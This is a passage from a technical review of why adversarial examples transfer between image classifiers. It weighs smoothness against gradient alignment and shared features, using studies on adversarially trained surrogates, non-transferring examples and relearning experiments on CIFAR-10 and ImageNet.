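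Adversarial training penalises this rise in loss, so it penalises curvature, and does so more heavily as the training budget grows. At a true minimum the input gradient would be zero, and a gradient attack would have no direction to follow, but at real images the gradient $g$ is nonzero. It adds about $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ to the rise, so adversarial training also shrinks the gradient.

They measured both properties on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 surrogates and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ResNet-50 surrogates. As the training budget grew, curvature dropped steeply at first and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary targets declined gradually. Transfer improved while curvature was dropping quickly and worsened once it had levelled off.

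If the feature explanation is right, alignment should rise along with transfer. Zhang and colleagues found no such rise. Even at their smallest training budget, 0.01, alignment with a VGG-16 was 0.139, compared with 0.141 for an ordinary surrogate. But they measured alignment only at the original image, so the explanation could still be right if alignment rose later on the attack's path.

### A prediction about the attack budget

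If smoothness improves transfer, it should help more at larger attack budgets, because the gradient can change direction more over a longer distance. The results of Zhang and colleagues mostly fit this prediction. On ImageNette, replacing an ordinary surrogate with an adversarially trained one raised untargeted success against VGG-16 from 11.2% to 14.7% at a budget of 4/255, from 28.7% to 52.1% at 8/255, and from 61.7% to 96.5% at 16/255. Against DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained surrogate did worse at 4/255 (65.3% compared with 70.7%) and about as well at the two larger budgets, where both surrogates were close to 100%.

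Zhang and colleagues also sent their ImageNette examples to a commercial classifier run by Alibaba. At an attack budget of 8/255, untargeted success was 18.6% for the ordinary surrogate, 35.0% for one trained with budget 1, and 15.6% for one trained with budget 5. At 16/255, the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%. The same effect therefore appears past the peak, where the most robust surrogate, trained with budget 5, did slightly worse than the ordinary one at the smaller attack budget and better at the larger one.

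Across all their CIFAR-10 surrogates, including those described below, the correlation between alignment and success against a ResNet-50 fell from 0.91 to 0.76 as the attack budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. The correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.54 to 0.75. The other three CIFAR-10 targets showed the same trends. Across both datasets, the two properties together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the target and the budget. Adding the surrogate's accuracy and how easily it was fooled explained little more.

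These are correlations between networks trained in different ways, and the training may have changed other things too. The shift with attack budget is more persuasive than the size of the correlations, because an explanation based only on which features the surrogate uses gives no obvious reason for the shift.

### Changing one property without the other

To separate smoothness from alignment, Zhang and colleagues trained surrogates with methods that affect the two differently. Four of the methods alter the training data. Mixup blends two images and their labels, CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another, Cutout blanks out part of an image, and label smoothing moves some probability in each label to the other classes. Zhang and colleagues expected surrogates trained on altered data to align less well with targets trained on the original data. They explain the loss of alignment under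 adversarial training in the same way.

All four methods reduced alignment on CIFAR-10. Cutout, the only one that doesn't change the labels, reduced it the least, and had almost no effect on ImageNette. Adversarial examples from nearly all the surrogates trained on altered data transferred worse than those from ordinary surrogates, often much worse, even though several of the surrogates trained on altered data classified clean images more accurately.

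Other methods penalise gradients instead of changing the data. One adds the length of the input gradient to the training loss. The table shows three cases on CIFAR-10 that nearly isolate one property or set the two against each other. The value before each arrow is for an ordinary ResNet-18 surrogate, and the value after it is for the altered one. The first two cases use an attack budget of 8/255.

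| Surrogate's training | Target model | Smoothness | Alignment | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient penalty | Ordinary VGG-16 | Much better | 0.141 → 0.139 | 71.4% → 93.2% |
| Label smoothing | Ordinary VGG-16 | Better | 0.141 → 0.047 | 71.4% → about 46% |
| Mixup | VGG-16 trained with mixup | Mostly worse | 0.038 → 0.160 | 69.3% → 54.4% |

The gradient penalty comes closest to testing smoothness alone, because alignment at the original image stayed the same and the surrogate saw no altered images. Success still rose by over 20 points. With mixup, alignment quadrupled but success fell. Alignment at the original image cannot by itself explain either result.

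Zhang and colleagues take label smoothing as evidence that extra smoothness can't make up for a large loss of alignment. I think the way they measure smoothness makes this evidence weaker than it looks.

Halving a loss everywhere halves its curvature but doesn't change the direction of any gradient, so an attack that uses only the gradient's direction would take the same steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower curvature under label smoothing to its effect on gradient length. The surrogate's gradient may therefore be shorter without its direction being any more stable. A better measure would divide the curvature by the gradient's length, as the condition from Bartlett and colleagues does.

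The size of the label-smoothing effect also depends on the attack. With AutoAttack, adversarial examples made on the ordinary surrogate succeeded against VGG-16 54.5% of the time, compared with 49.7% for those made on a label-smoothed one. That gap is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

The gradient-penalty result has a similar weakness, because that method also shortens gradients. But shortening alone could not have improved transfer, so the penalty must have changed something else. It probably made the gradient steadier. It may also have made the surrogate rely less on fragile features, since a model must respond steeply to its input to use a feature that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Smoothness can therefore improve transfer without better alignment at the image, but it isn't clear that the surrogate's features stayed the same.

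### Flat regions of the loss

Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect on it. Attacks on a network in such a region may depend less on the details of one training run. Zhang and colleagues found that this method also made surrogates smoother in the input, but less so than penalising the input gradient directly. It also improved the surrogates' alignment with ordinary targets.

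Zhang and colleagues also tested LGV, a method that continues training a finished network at a high learning rate, saves copies of it along the way, and attacks them together. Starting from an ordinary surrogate, LGV raised targeted success against DenseNet-121 from 36.4% to 53.4% at a budget of 4/255. Starting from a surrogate trained by sharpness-aware minimisation, it lowered success from 55.8% to 51.3%. The researchers think the extra training moved that surrogate out of a region that was already good for transfer. If so, the benefit of spreading an attack over many nearby networks depends on which networks they are.

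Stopping a surrogate's training early would be another useful test. If its gradient were steadier than the fully trained network's, adversarial examples made on it should transfer better, even though it was never trained on such examples.

### Newer studies that seem to disagree

Three later studies compared ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates on a larger scale. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained surrogates transfer better to both ordinary and adversarially trained targets. They used four small ImageNet architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each trained both ways.

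In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 models and found that attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were either both defended or both undefended. Their defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks, most of them adversarially trained.

The table gives the targets' plain error rates. The ranges cover the least robust, the median and the most robust of the defended surrogates.

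| Study and attack budget | Ordinary targets, ordinary surrogate | Ordinary targets, robust surrogate | Robust targets, ordinary surrogate | Robust targets, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, ImageNet, 16/255 | 67.1% | 73.4% | 51.9% | 86.8% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 77.4% | 20.7–28.2% | 14.8% | 19.4–21.3% |
| Fenaux and colleagues, ImageNet, 4/255 | 57.4% | 29.6–32.4% | 30.0% | 31.8–32.7% |

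These rates include errors on clean images. In the study by Fenaux and colleagues, the robust ImageNet targets misclassified 28.3% of images without an attack, so the last row shows that the attacks had only small effects on them.

Both studies found that robust surrogates work better against robust targets. Their results differ for ordinary targets, probably because of the budgets they used. Awad and colleagues trained their surrogates with an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and attacked with a budget eight times as large. Fenaux and colleagues attacked at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the budgets that RobustBench uses to test defences. A surrogate with an effective defence will resist many attacks at those budgets, and an example that fails on the surrogate is unlikely to fool another model.

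Still, the surrogates of Awad and colleagues were more than slightly robust by the standard of Springer and colleagues. Changing every number in an ImageNet-sized image by 2/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 3, which is 30 times the training budget at which transfer to convolutional targets peaked. How much robustness is too much seems to depend on the size of the attack, as in the Alibaba results.

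*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* shows how attack size affects transfer within one study. It used only images that every model classified correctly. At an attack size of 16/255, examples made with a plain iterative attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks 6.2% of the time on average, while examples made with the same attack on a robust Swin transformer fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time. At 4/255, examples from a robust ResNet-50 fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on only 5.6% of images.

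The last figure, 5.6%, is a share of all images. The attack fooled the robust surrogate itself on only 32.2% of them, so the transfer rate among images that fooled the surrogate could be as high as 5.6/32.2, or 17%. Fenaux and colleagues also counted errors on all images, which makes a surrogate that is hard to fool look worse.

The paper suggests that high untargeted success at 16/255 may come from general damage to the image rather than shared weaknesses. That is a reasonable concern about its own 78.5% success rate and the results of Awad and colleagues. But general damage doesn't explain the targeted results of Springer and colleagues, because it would not make ViT predict one particular class out of 1,000 a third of the time.

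### Does more robustness mean more transfer?

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's robustness predicts how well its examples transfer. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under direct attack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used these ten as surrogates against the other defended models. For each of the nine attacks, the correlation between robustness and transfer was between −0.5 and 0.5. They concluded that the surrogate's robustness is not a significant factor.

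Ten surrogates are too few to support that conclusion. A measured correlation of 0.5 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. The correlation would also be near zero if transfer rose and then fell, as it did for Springer and colleagues. And the test included no ordinary surrogates or targets, so it can't show whether a little robustness helps against ordinary networks.

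Another of their results is more informative about causes. LGV, one of their nine attacks, gives the surrogate extra training without adversarial examples. When they applied it to the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, errors rose by 89.5 points on ordinary targets but by only 3.8 points on robust ones. A momentum-based attack using the same surrogate without extra training raised errors by 26.8 and 15.6 points, respectively. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training undoes the surrogate's robustness. If they are right, a short period of training can switch a network from sharing weaknesses with robust models to sharing them with ordinary ones.

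Alignment can explain why adversarial examples from robust surrogates transfer well to robust targets. Zhang and colleagues found that alignment with an adversarially trained VGG-16 was 0.131 for an ordinary surrogate and 0.178 for an adversarially trained one. When the target was a VGG-16 adversarially trained with budget 0.05, training the surrogate the same way raised untargeted success from 22.5% to 69.6%. But when the target was trained with CutMix, mixup or label smoothing, a surrogate trained the same way did worse than an ordinary one.

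Shared features are a plausible reason for the better alignment. Awad and colleagues support this with maps of the pixels that influenced each network's answer. For a photograph of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network's map highlighted the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network's map highlighted feather texture and patches of background. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that robust networks with different architectures were sensitive to similar parts of an image. But two networks can respond to the same part of an image in different ways, and a steadier gradient would produce a tidier map whatever features the network used.

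The overlap between robust models is also limited. In the same paper, examples made at 4/255 on one robust classifier fooled another on an average of 5.8% of images. Direct attacks on those classifiers succeeded on 14% to 42% of images, so the transferred attacks were roughly a fifth as successful.

### Separating smoothness from shared features

Smoothness alone cannot make a targeted attack transfer. If the surrogate and the target had nothing in common, a steadier gradient would only lead the attack more reliably to changes that don't affect the target. The two models must share some structure, whether features, similar linear weights or similar overlaps between features. It remains unclear whether slight adversarial training increases what the models share or makes the structure they already share easier for an attack to find.

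The evidence favours the second possibility, smoothness, as the explanation for the rise in transfer. The benefit grows with the attack budget, training with a gradient penalty instead of adversarial examples produces a similar benefit, and strong attacks on ordinary surrogates can also transfer to transformers. Smoothness has more difficulty explaining why transfer falls at higher training budgets, since those surrogates are at least as smooth. The fall is consistent with the surrogates losing alignment with ordinary targets, as would happen if they stopped using the targets' fragile features.

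A cleaner experiment would keep the surrogate's weights, and therefore its features, fixed and make only its gradient steadier, by averaging the gradient over many points near the image at every step. This could be done for an ordinary surrogate and a slightly robust one until their gradients changed direction equally little along the attack's path. If the slightly robust surrogate then lost its advantage, steadiness would be enough to explain it. If it kept the advantage, it must share more features with the targets. The attack used by Springer and colleagues already included some averaging, through momentum and random resizing, and the slightly robust surrogate still did far better. That is some evidence for shared features, but a single random resizing per step may leave much of the difference in steadiness.

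The opposite experiment would vary the features and hold gradient steadiness fixed. One could add a faint predictive pattern to the training images of some surrogates but not others, and adjust a gradient penalty until all of them had equally steady gradients. The feature explanation predicts that adversarial examples from surrogates trained with the pattern will transfer better to targets that also learned it, but no better to other targets. Repeating the experiment with slight adversarial training would show whether that training removes unshared patterns before shared ones. The feature explanation depends on this, but nobody seems to have tested it.

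## Adversarial examples that do not transfer

An ordinary targeted attack on a CIFAR-10 network produces many examples that fail on a second network of the same design. Nakkiran found a way to make nearly all of them fail. This makes it possible to test the non-robust-feature account, which predicts that a new network learns nothing useful from examples that do not transfer.

### Fooling one network and sparing its sisters

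Nakkiran trained one ResNet-18 as the surrogate and ten more as its sisters, with the same data but different random starting weights. The attack looks for a perturbed image $x'$ that the surrogate assigns to a wrong class $t$ while the sisters still give the correct class $y$. It minimises

$$J(x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J_i(x', y) \quad \text{within the budget}$$

where $J$ is the surrogate's loss and $J_i$ is the loss of sister $i$. The sisters' term has almost no effect while they are sure of the correct class, because their loss is then nearly flat. Once they begin to waver, it pushes back.

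The attacks ran for ten steps, with perturbations of at most 8/255 in L-infinity or 2.5 in L2. Nakkiran tested the examples on a new ResNet-18 not used in the attack. He also repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next class in the list as the target.

| Attack | Surrogate gives class $t$ | New network gives class $t$ | Clean accuracy after relabelling | Clean images given the next class |
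|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L-infinity, sparing the sisters | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, sparing the sisters | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The 2.5% accuracy is below the 10% expected from guessing because the new network learned the visible shapes, whose labels were all wrong by one class. But training on unperturbed images with shifted labels should make a network predict the next class over 90% of the time. The lower figure of 75.9% suggests that the network also learned patterns from the perturbations, and that these patterns did not help it classify clean images.

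The sisters' outputs reflect the total effect of a perturbation. They might keep classifying a picture as a dog because the perturbation contains no patterns they respond to, or because it contains frog patterns and enough extra dog patterns to cancel them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and also tried random target classes, so that extra dog patterns would be unrelated to the label while frog patterns would still predict "frog". Clean accuracy was 11.3%, compared with 62.0% for ordinary examples, which makes cancellation unlikely. The perturbations could still have contained a faint frog pattern if the surrogate's own quirks were easier for the network to learn.

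### Subtracting what the networks share

Nakkiran found it somewhat surprising that the examples also spared networks outside the ensemble. The gradient-alignment account offers a simple reason. Suppose each network's gradient for the target class has length 1 and consists of a part common to all networks and a private part unrelated to anyone else's. Any two networks then have the same alignment, $c$. Let $u$ be the surrogate's gradient, $\bar g$ the average gradient of $k$ sisters, and $v$ the gradient of a new network. If the attacker moves along $u - \bar g$, the effect on the new network is proportional to

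$$v^\top (u - \bar g) = c - c = 0$$

The subtraction removes the common part completely, and the new network has nothing else in common with the surrogate. The surrogate still responds, because its private part remains. To affect the surrogate as much as an ordinary attack does, the perturbation must be longer by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 1/k}{1 - c}}$$

With an alignment of 0.3 and ten sisters, this length ratio is 1.25. With one sister it is 1.69, because the attacker also subtracts that sister's whole private part. At an alignment of 0.02, typical of the ImageNet networks described earlier, the extra length with ten sisters is only about 6%.

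Nakkiran reports that a version of the attack that does this subtraction works well for small budgets. The loss above works better for larger budgets, where the gradients change during the attack.

Two studies fit the same explanation. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) trained eight pairs of small MNIST networks to have parallel input gradients and eight to have perpendicular ones. The median transfer rate was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* (2020) reports that transfer also falls as gradients become less similar among networks not trained to differ.

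So removing the aligned part explains the failure to transfer at least as well as the absence of features does. But it needs an added premise to explain why training on these perturbations doesn't produce a model that can classify clean images. A linear classifier trained on the perturbations alone would learn the direction $u - \bar g$, which contains none of the common part. This classifier would be useless on clean images only if the common part predicts their labels. The alignment formula gives no reason to expect this. The non-robust-feature account does, and so does the linearity account, in which the common part is the linear classifier that all the networks resemble.

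### Fragility from label noise alone

Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile patterns. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every pixel value near 1) or all black (near −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each value. One label in ten is wrong. A linear classifier that averages the pixel values can tell black from white even if an attacker changes each value by up to 0.9.

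A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 of these images, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, was far more fragile. A change of 0.01 per number flipped its answer on almost every test image. After one pass through the data, the network had learned the obvious boundary and was still robust. It became fragile by bending that boundary around the mislabelled images. Label noise and pixel noise are both necessary. Without pixel noise, the network could not tell a mislabelled white image from a correctly labelled one.

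Real datasets contain some wrong labels too. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) found several in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and showed that adversarially trained networks do not fit some of them. But removing noisy labels was not enough to make a network robust.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved that, given enough data, any classifier that fits every noisy label can be fooled on at least a quarter of inputs. For MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.2, they estimate that this would require more than $10^{784}$ images. (Dividing each pixel's range into fifths gives about $10^{548}$, which is also unattainable.) They also describe a dataset on which at least one classifier fits the noise and stays robust. The harm label noise does in practice therefore depends on how networks fit it, which the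 theorem does not cover.

The flaws in the toy task and the CIFAR-10 attack have different sources. In the toy task, the flaw comes from the particular training images. Two networks trained on the same mislabelled images might bend their boundaries in similar ways, and adversarial examples would then transfer between them. Nakkiran does not report transfer rates for this task. In the CIFAR-10 attack, the surrogate, the sisters and the new network all had the same training images, so the flaw must depend on the random start or some other chance feature of one training run.

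### Does failure to transfer support the feature account?

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed both results. They replied that fixing flaws in models would still not be enough, since some adversarial examples do come from features. They used the black and white squares as further evidence that the dataset matters, because ordinary networks stay robust on them when there is no label noise or overfitting.

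They also argued that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between transfer and features, because when the examples stopped transferring, new networks also stopped learning from them. When they added the new dataset to their plot of five architectures, its point fell on the existing trend. This fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original five points compare architectures on one set of perturbations, while the sixth compares two sets of perturbations and lies far from the other five.

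The argument itself is sound because transfer and relearning are separate measurements, and either could have failed without the other. Transfer tests how networks trained on clean images respond to perturbed ones. Relearning does the reverse, training a network on perturbed images and testing it on clean ones.

There is room to dispute what relearning measures, though. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for two epochs, kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unperturbed images reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Wallace concluded that a trained network's wrong labels contain information about that network, and that a new network can use them to recover some of what the first one learned, even without perturbations.

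Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restates their own hypothesis, since what leaks must be features that work on clean images. They also pointed to Nakkiran's dataset, in which every label is also the first network's answer, yet a new network trained on it does not recover the first network's ability. This answers the strong form of Wallace's objection, because it shows that agreement with the first network's answers is not enough for relearning and that the content of the perturbation matters.

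### Scoring ordinary examples

Nakkiran's examples come from an attack designed to produce them. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks produce something similar. They trained four copies of the attacked network from different random starts and averaged their output probabilities, $\tilde f$. The score of an example is the amount by which the perturbation moves that average, compared with the typical difference between clean images of the two classes involved:

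$$\frac{\mathrm{JS}\big(\tilde f(x),\, \tilde f(x^{*})\big)}{\text{average JS between clean images of the two classes}}$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical sets of probabilities and largest for sets that do not overlap. The score is 1 if perturbing a dog image changes the copies' probabilities as much as replacing it with a real frog image would. The score is near 0 if the perturbation hardly changes their probabilities, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an adversarial bug.

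The table gives results for ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 under a 100-step targeted attack. The shares cover only examples that changed the attacked network's answer. The last two columns are for networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation.

| Attack budget | Accuracy under attack, ordinary training | Scores below 0.05, ordinary training | Accuracy under attack, sharpness-aware | Scores below 0.05, sharpness-aware |
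|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 51.4% | 79.1% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 32.3% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 10.4% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable both because they rely on predictive but brittle features and because each trained network has its own irregular blind spots. Weak attacks often find the blind spots, while stronger attacks mainly change features. The researchers add that the two kinds of weakness probably lie on a spectrum.

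The boundary account explains the effect of the budget without assuming two kinds of weakness. An attack at 1/255 can only just cross the surrogate's boundary and may not reach the copies' boundaries if they lie a little further out, while an attack at 8/255 goes well past all of them.

An example can also affect the copies and still get a low score, because a confident network's probabilities barely change at first. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points in a two-class network, and a perturbation cuts the lead to 5.5, almost halfway to the boundary. The probability of the correct class falls only from 99.995% to 99.6%, and the example scores about 0.04.

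A high score is also not the same as transfer. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, almost none of Crawford and colleagues' examples scored below 0.05, yet nearly half of Nakkiran's ordinary examples failed to produce the chosen class in a new network. The two studies used different ResNets and numbers of steps, but most of the gap probably arises because a perturbation can change a network's probabilities a lot without producing the chosen class.

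### When transfer defines a feature

Crawford and colleagues state that the score rests on the assumption that a perturbation has changed features of the data if the copies' answers change a lot, and has mostly used some other weakness if they don't. This rule makes it true by definition that feature-based examples transfer. Examples that transfer are classed as using features and the rest as bugs, so no transfer rate could count against the account.

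The rule can also misclassify bugs as features and features as bugs. The four copies learned from the same images, so if they all acquired a flaw by fitting the same mislabelled image, the rule would count that flaw as a feature of the data. Training the copies on separate images would correct this. Conversely, the XOR digits of Tramèr and colleagues contain a perfectly predictive feature that linear models cannot represent, so if the copies were linear models, the rule would count an attack on that feature as a bug.

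*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* reports a more extreme case, in which the attacks change a network's internal activations. If a second network computes the same function but its internal space is rotated, an attack on a 512-dimensional layer typically keeps only about 3.5% of its effect when transferred to that network. In the experiments, such attacks mostly failed to transfer among ten ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. Failure to transfer therefore does not by itself prove that two networks use different features. This doesn't undermine Crawford and colleagues' score, because networks that compute the same function must respond identically to a changed input.

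### Evidence from outside the circle

Relearning avoids the circularity because it measures accuracy on clean test images, which the definition does not fix. However, both Nakkiran and Crawford et al. ran it on examples built not to fool an ensemble. Nobody has shown that training on the low-scoring half of an ordinary attack's examples at 1/255 also gives low accuracy on clean images.

The check with training augmentations involves only the attacked network. Crawford and colleagues had trained it on randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured images, so it should rely on features that survive such changes. They applied the same changes to adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Ordinary examples kept the wrong class 95.1% of the time, but examples built not to fool the copies kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct class.

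The difference is striking, and measuring it involves no other network. But an attack that has to satisfy several networks at once may stop closer to the surrogate's boundary, and almost any disturbance would then undo its examples. A fair comparison would match the two groups by how confident the surrogate was in the wrong class. Non-transferring examples can also be robust in some respects. To help owners recognise stolen models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*, designed examples that still work after someone has pruned many of the network's weights but seldom fool unrelated networks.

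Crawford and colleagues plotted the loss around individual examples and found a narrow dip around low-scoring ones and a much gentler surface around high-scoring ones. They then used sharpness-aware minimisation to test whether flatter networks have fewer bugs. The low-scoring share of successful attacks fell from 51.4% to 9.2%, but the total number of successful attacks also fell, so the change is clearer as a share of all test images. The ordinary network was 94.1% accurate on clean images, so the attack at 1/255 fooled it on about 28% of test images, roughly 14% with low scores and 13% with higher ones. If the sharpness-aware network was about as accurate on clean images, the attack fooled it on about 15%, of which 1% had low scores and 14% higher ones. Nearly all of the gain in robustness came from the drop in low-scoring examples.

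*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed instead that sharpness-aware training makes networks rely more on robust features. To test that, Crawford and colleagues followed the copies' gradients and measured how far an image had to move before the attacked network misclassified it. The average L2 distance was 0.38 for both ordinary and sharpness-aware networks, and 1.61 for adversarially trained ones. This counts against the proposal, but the test is itself a transfer attack, so it also assumes that what transfers is a feature. The rise in accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% does not depend on that assumption.

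*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that one numerical measure of flatness can grow without limit while the network's predictions stay exactly the same. The change in attack success is better evidence than any flatness value.

Crawford and colleagues also used the score to study why networks trained on "robust" versions of a dataset keep so little accuracy under strong attack, a puzzle from the shared-feature accounts. At 8/255, such a network kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. Only 6.4% of the successful examples scored below 0.05, so bugs could not explain the gap. They concluded that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. In a second check, which did not involve transfer, they used this network to build another "robust" dataset. The changes to its images were faint, as they are when an ordinary network guides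 the process.

### Beyond copies of one network

All of this evidence comes from ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 or on SVHN, a set of small photographs of house numbers. On SVHN, sharpness-aware training cut the share of low scores at 3/255 from 22.3% to zero. Crawford and colleagues expect their assumption to fail where training runs differ a lot in performance. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers may be such a case, since their decision regions change more between runs than those of convolutional networks.

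If the ensemble included different architectures, many more examples would count as bugs. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found almost no similarity in where ordinary networks with different architectures are sensitive. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) reports that L-infinity perturbations built on one network model of the brain generally failed on others. Stronger attacks do transfer between very different architectures, so we can't conclude that these networks share no features.

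A study of model theft suggests that describing bugs as blind spots of one set of weights is too narrow. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for examples that fool a CIFAR-10 network and its imitations (new networks trained on the original's answers) but not networks trained independently on the true labels. With a perturbation budget of 0.01, the examples produced the original's wrong class 85% of the time on imitations and 42% of the time on independent networks. With a budget of 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%.

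The imitations started from fresh random weights, and some had a different architecture, yet they shared weaknesses with the original network that were less common in independently trained networks. Those weaknesses must be part of the function the original learned, since training on its outputs was enough to reproduce them. They fit neither of the two kinds well, because they are not general features of the task and do not depend on one set of weights.

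### What each account has to say

The gradient and boundary accounts fit non-transferring examples most easily. In the gradient account, these examples follow the part of a network's gradient that other networks don't share. In the boundary account, they lie where one network's boundary comes unusually close to the image, like the hole in VGG-16's map. Neither account explains why new networks learn nothing from them.

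The linearity account has more trouble explaining these examples. Networks that closely resemble one linear classifier should rarely produce them under ordinary attacks, yet half of the successes at 1/255 had low scores. Defenders of the account can reply that low scores partly reflect saturated probabilities, or that the non-linear remainder of each network causes these errors, as Goodfellow and colleagues allowed in 2014.

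Under the non-robust-feature account, adversarial examples that do not transfer must be bugs, and the relearning results support this for examples deliberately built not to transfer. Under the superposition account, they result from interference between features that other networks arrange differently. In the synthetic networks, the best attack always raised the target class's own inputs as well as interfering ones. The superposition account therefore predicts, unlike the non-robust-feature account, that an ordinary example that fails to transfer should still contain some information about its target class, and that a new network should be able to learn from it.

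An experimenter could test this by sorting the examples from a weak ordinary attack by score, matching the low-scoring and high-scoring groups in size and in the surrogate's confidence, and training a new network on each group. If the network trained on the low-scoring group learned nothing, the non-robust-feature account would gain support from examples that nobody had designed to be free of features. If that network learned a fair amount, a low score would not reliably indicate a bug. Measuring each group's gradient alignment with the copies would also show whether alignment alone predicts how much a new network learns.
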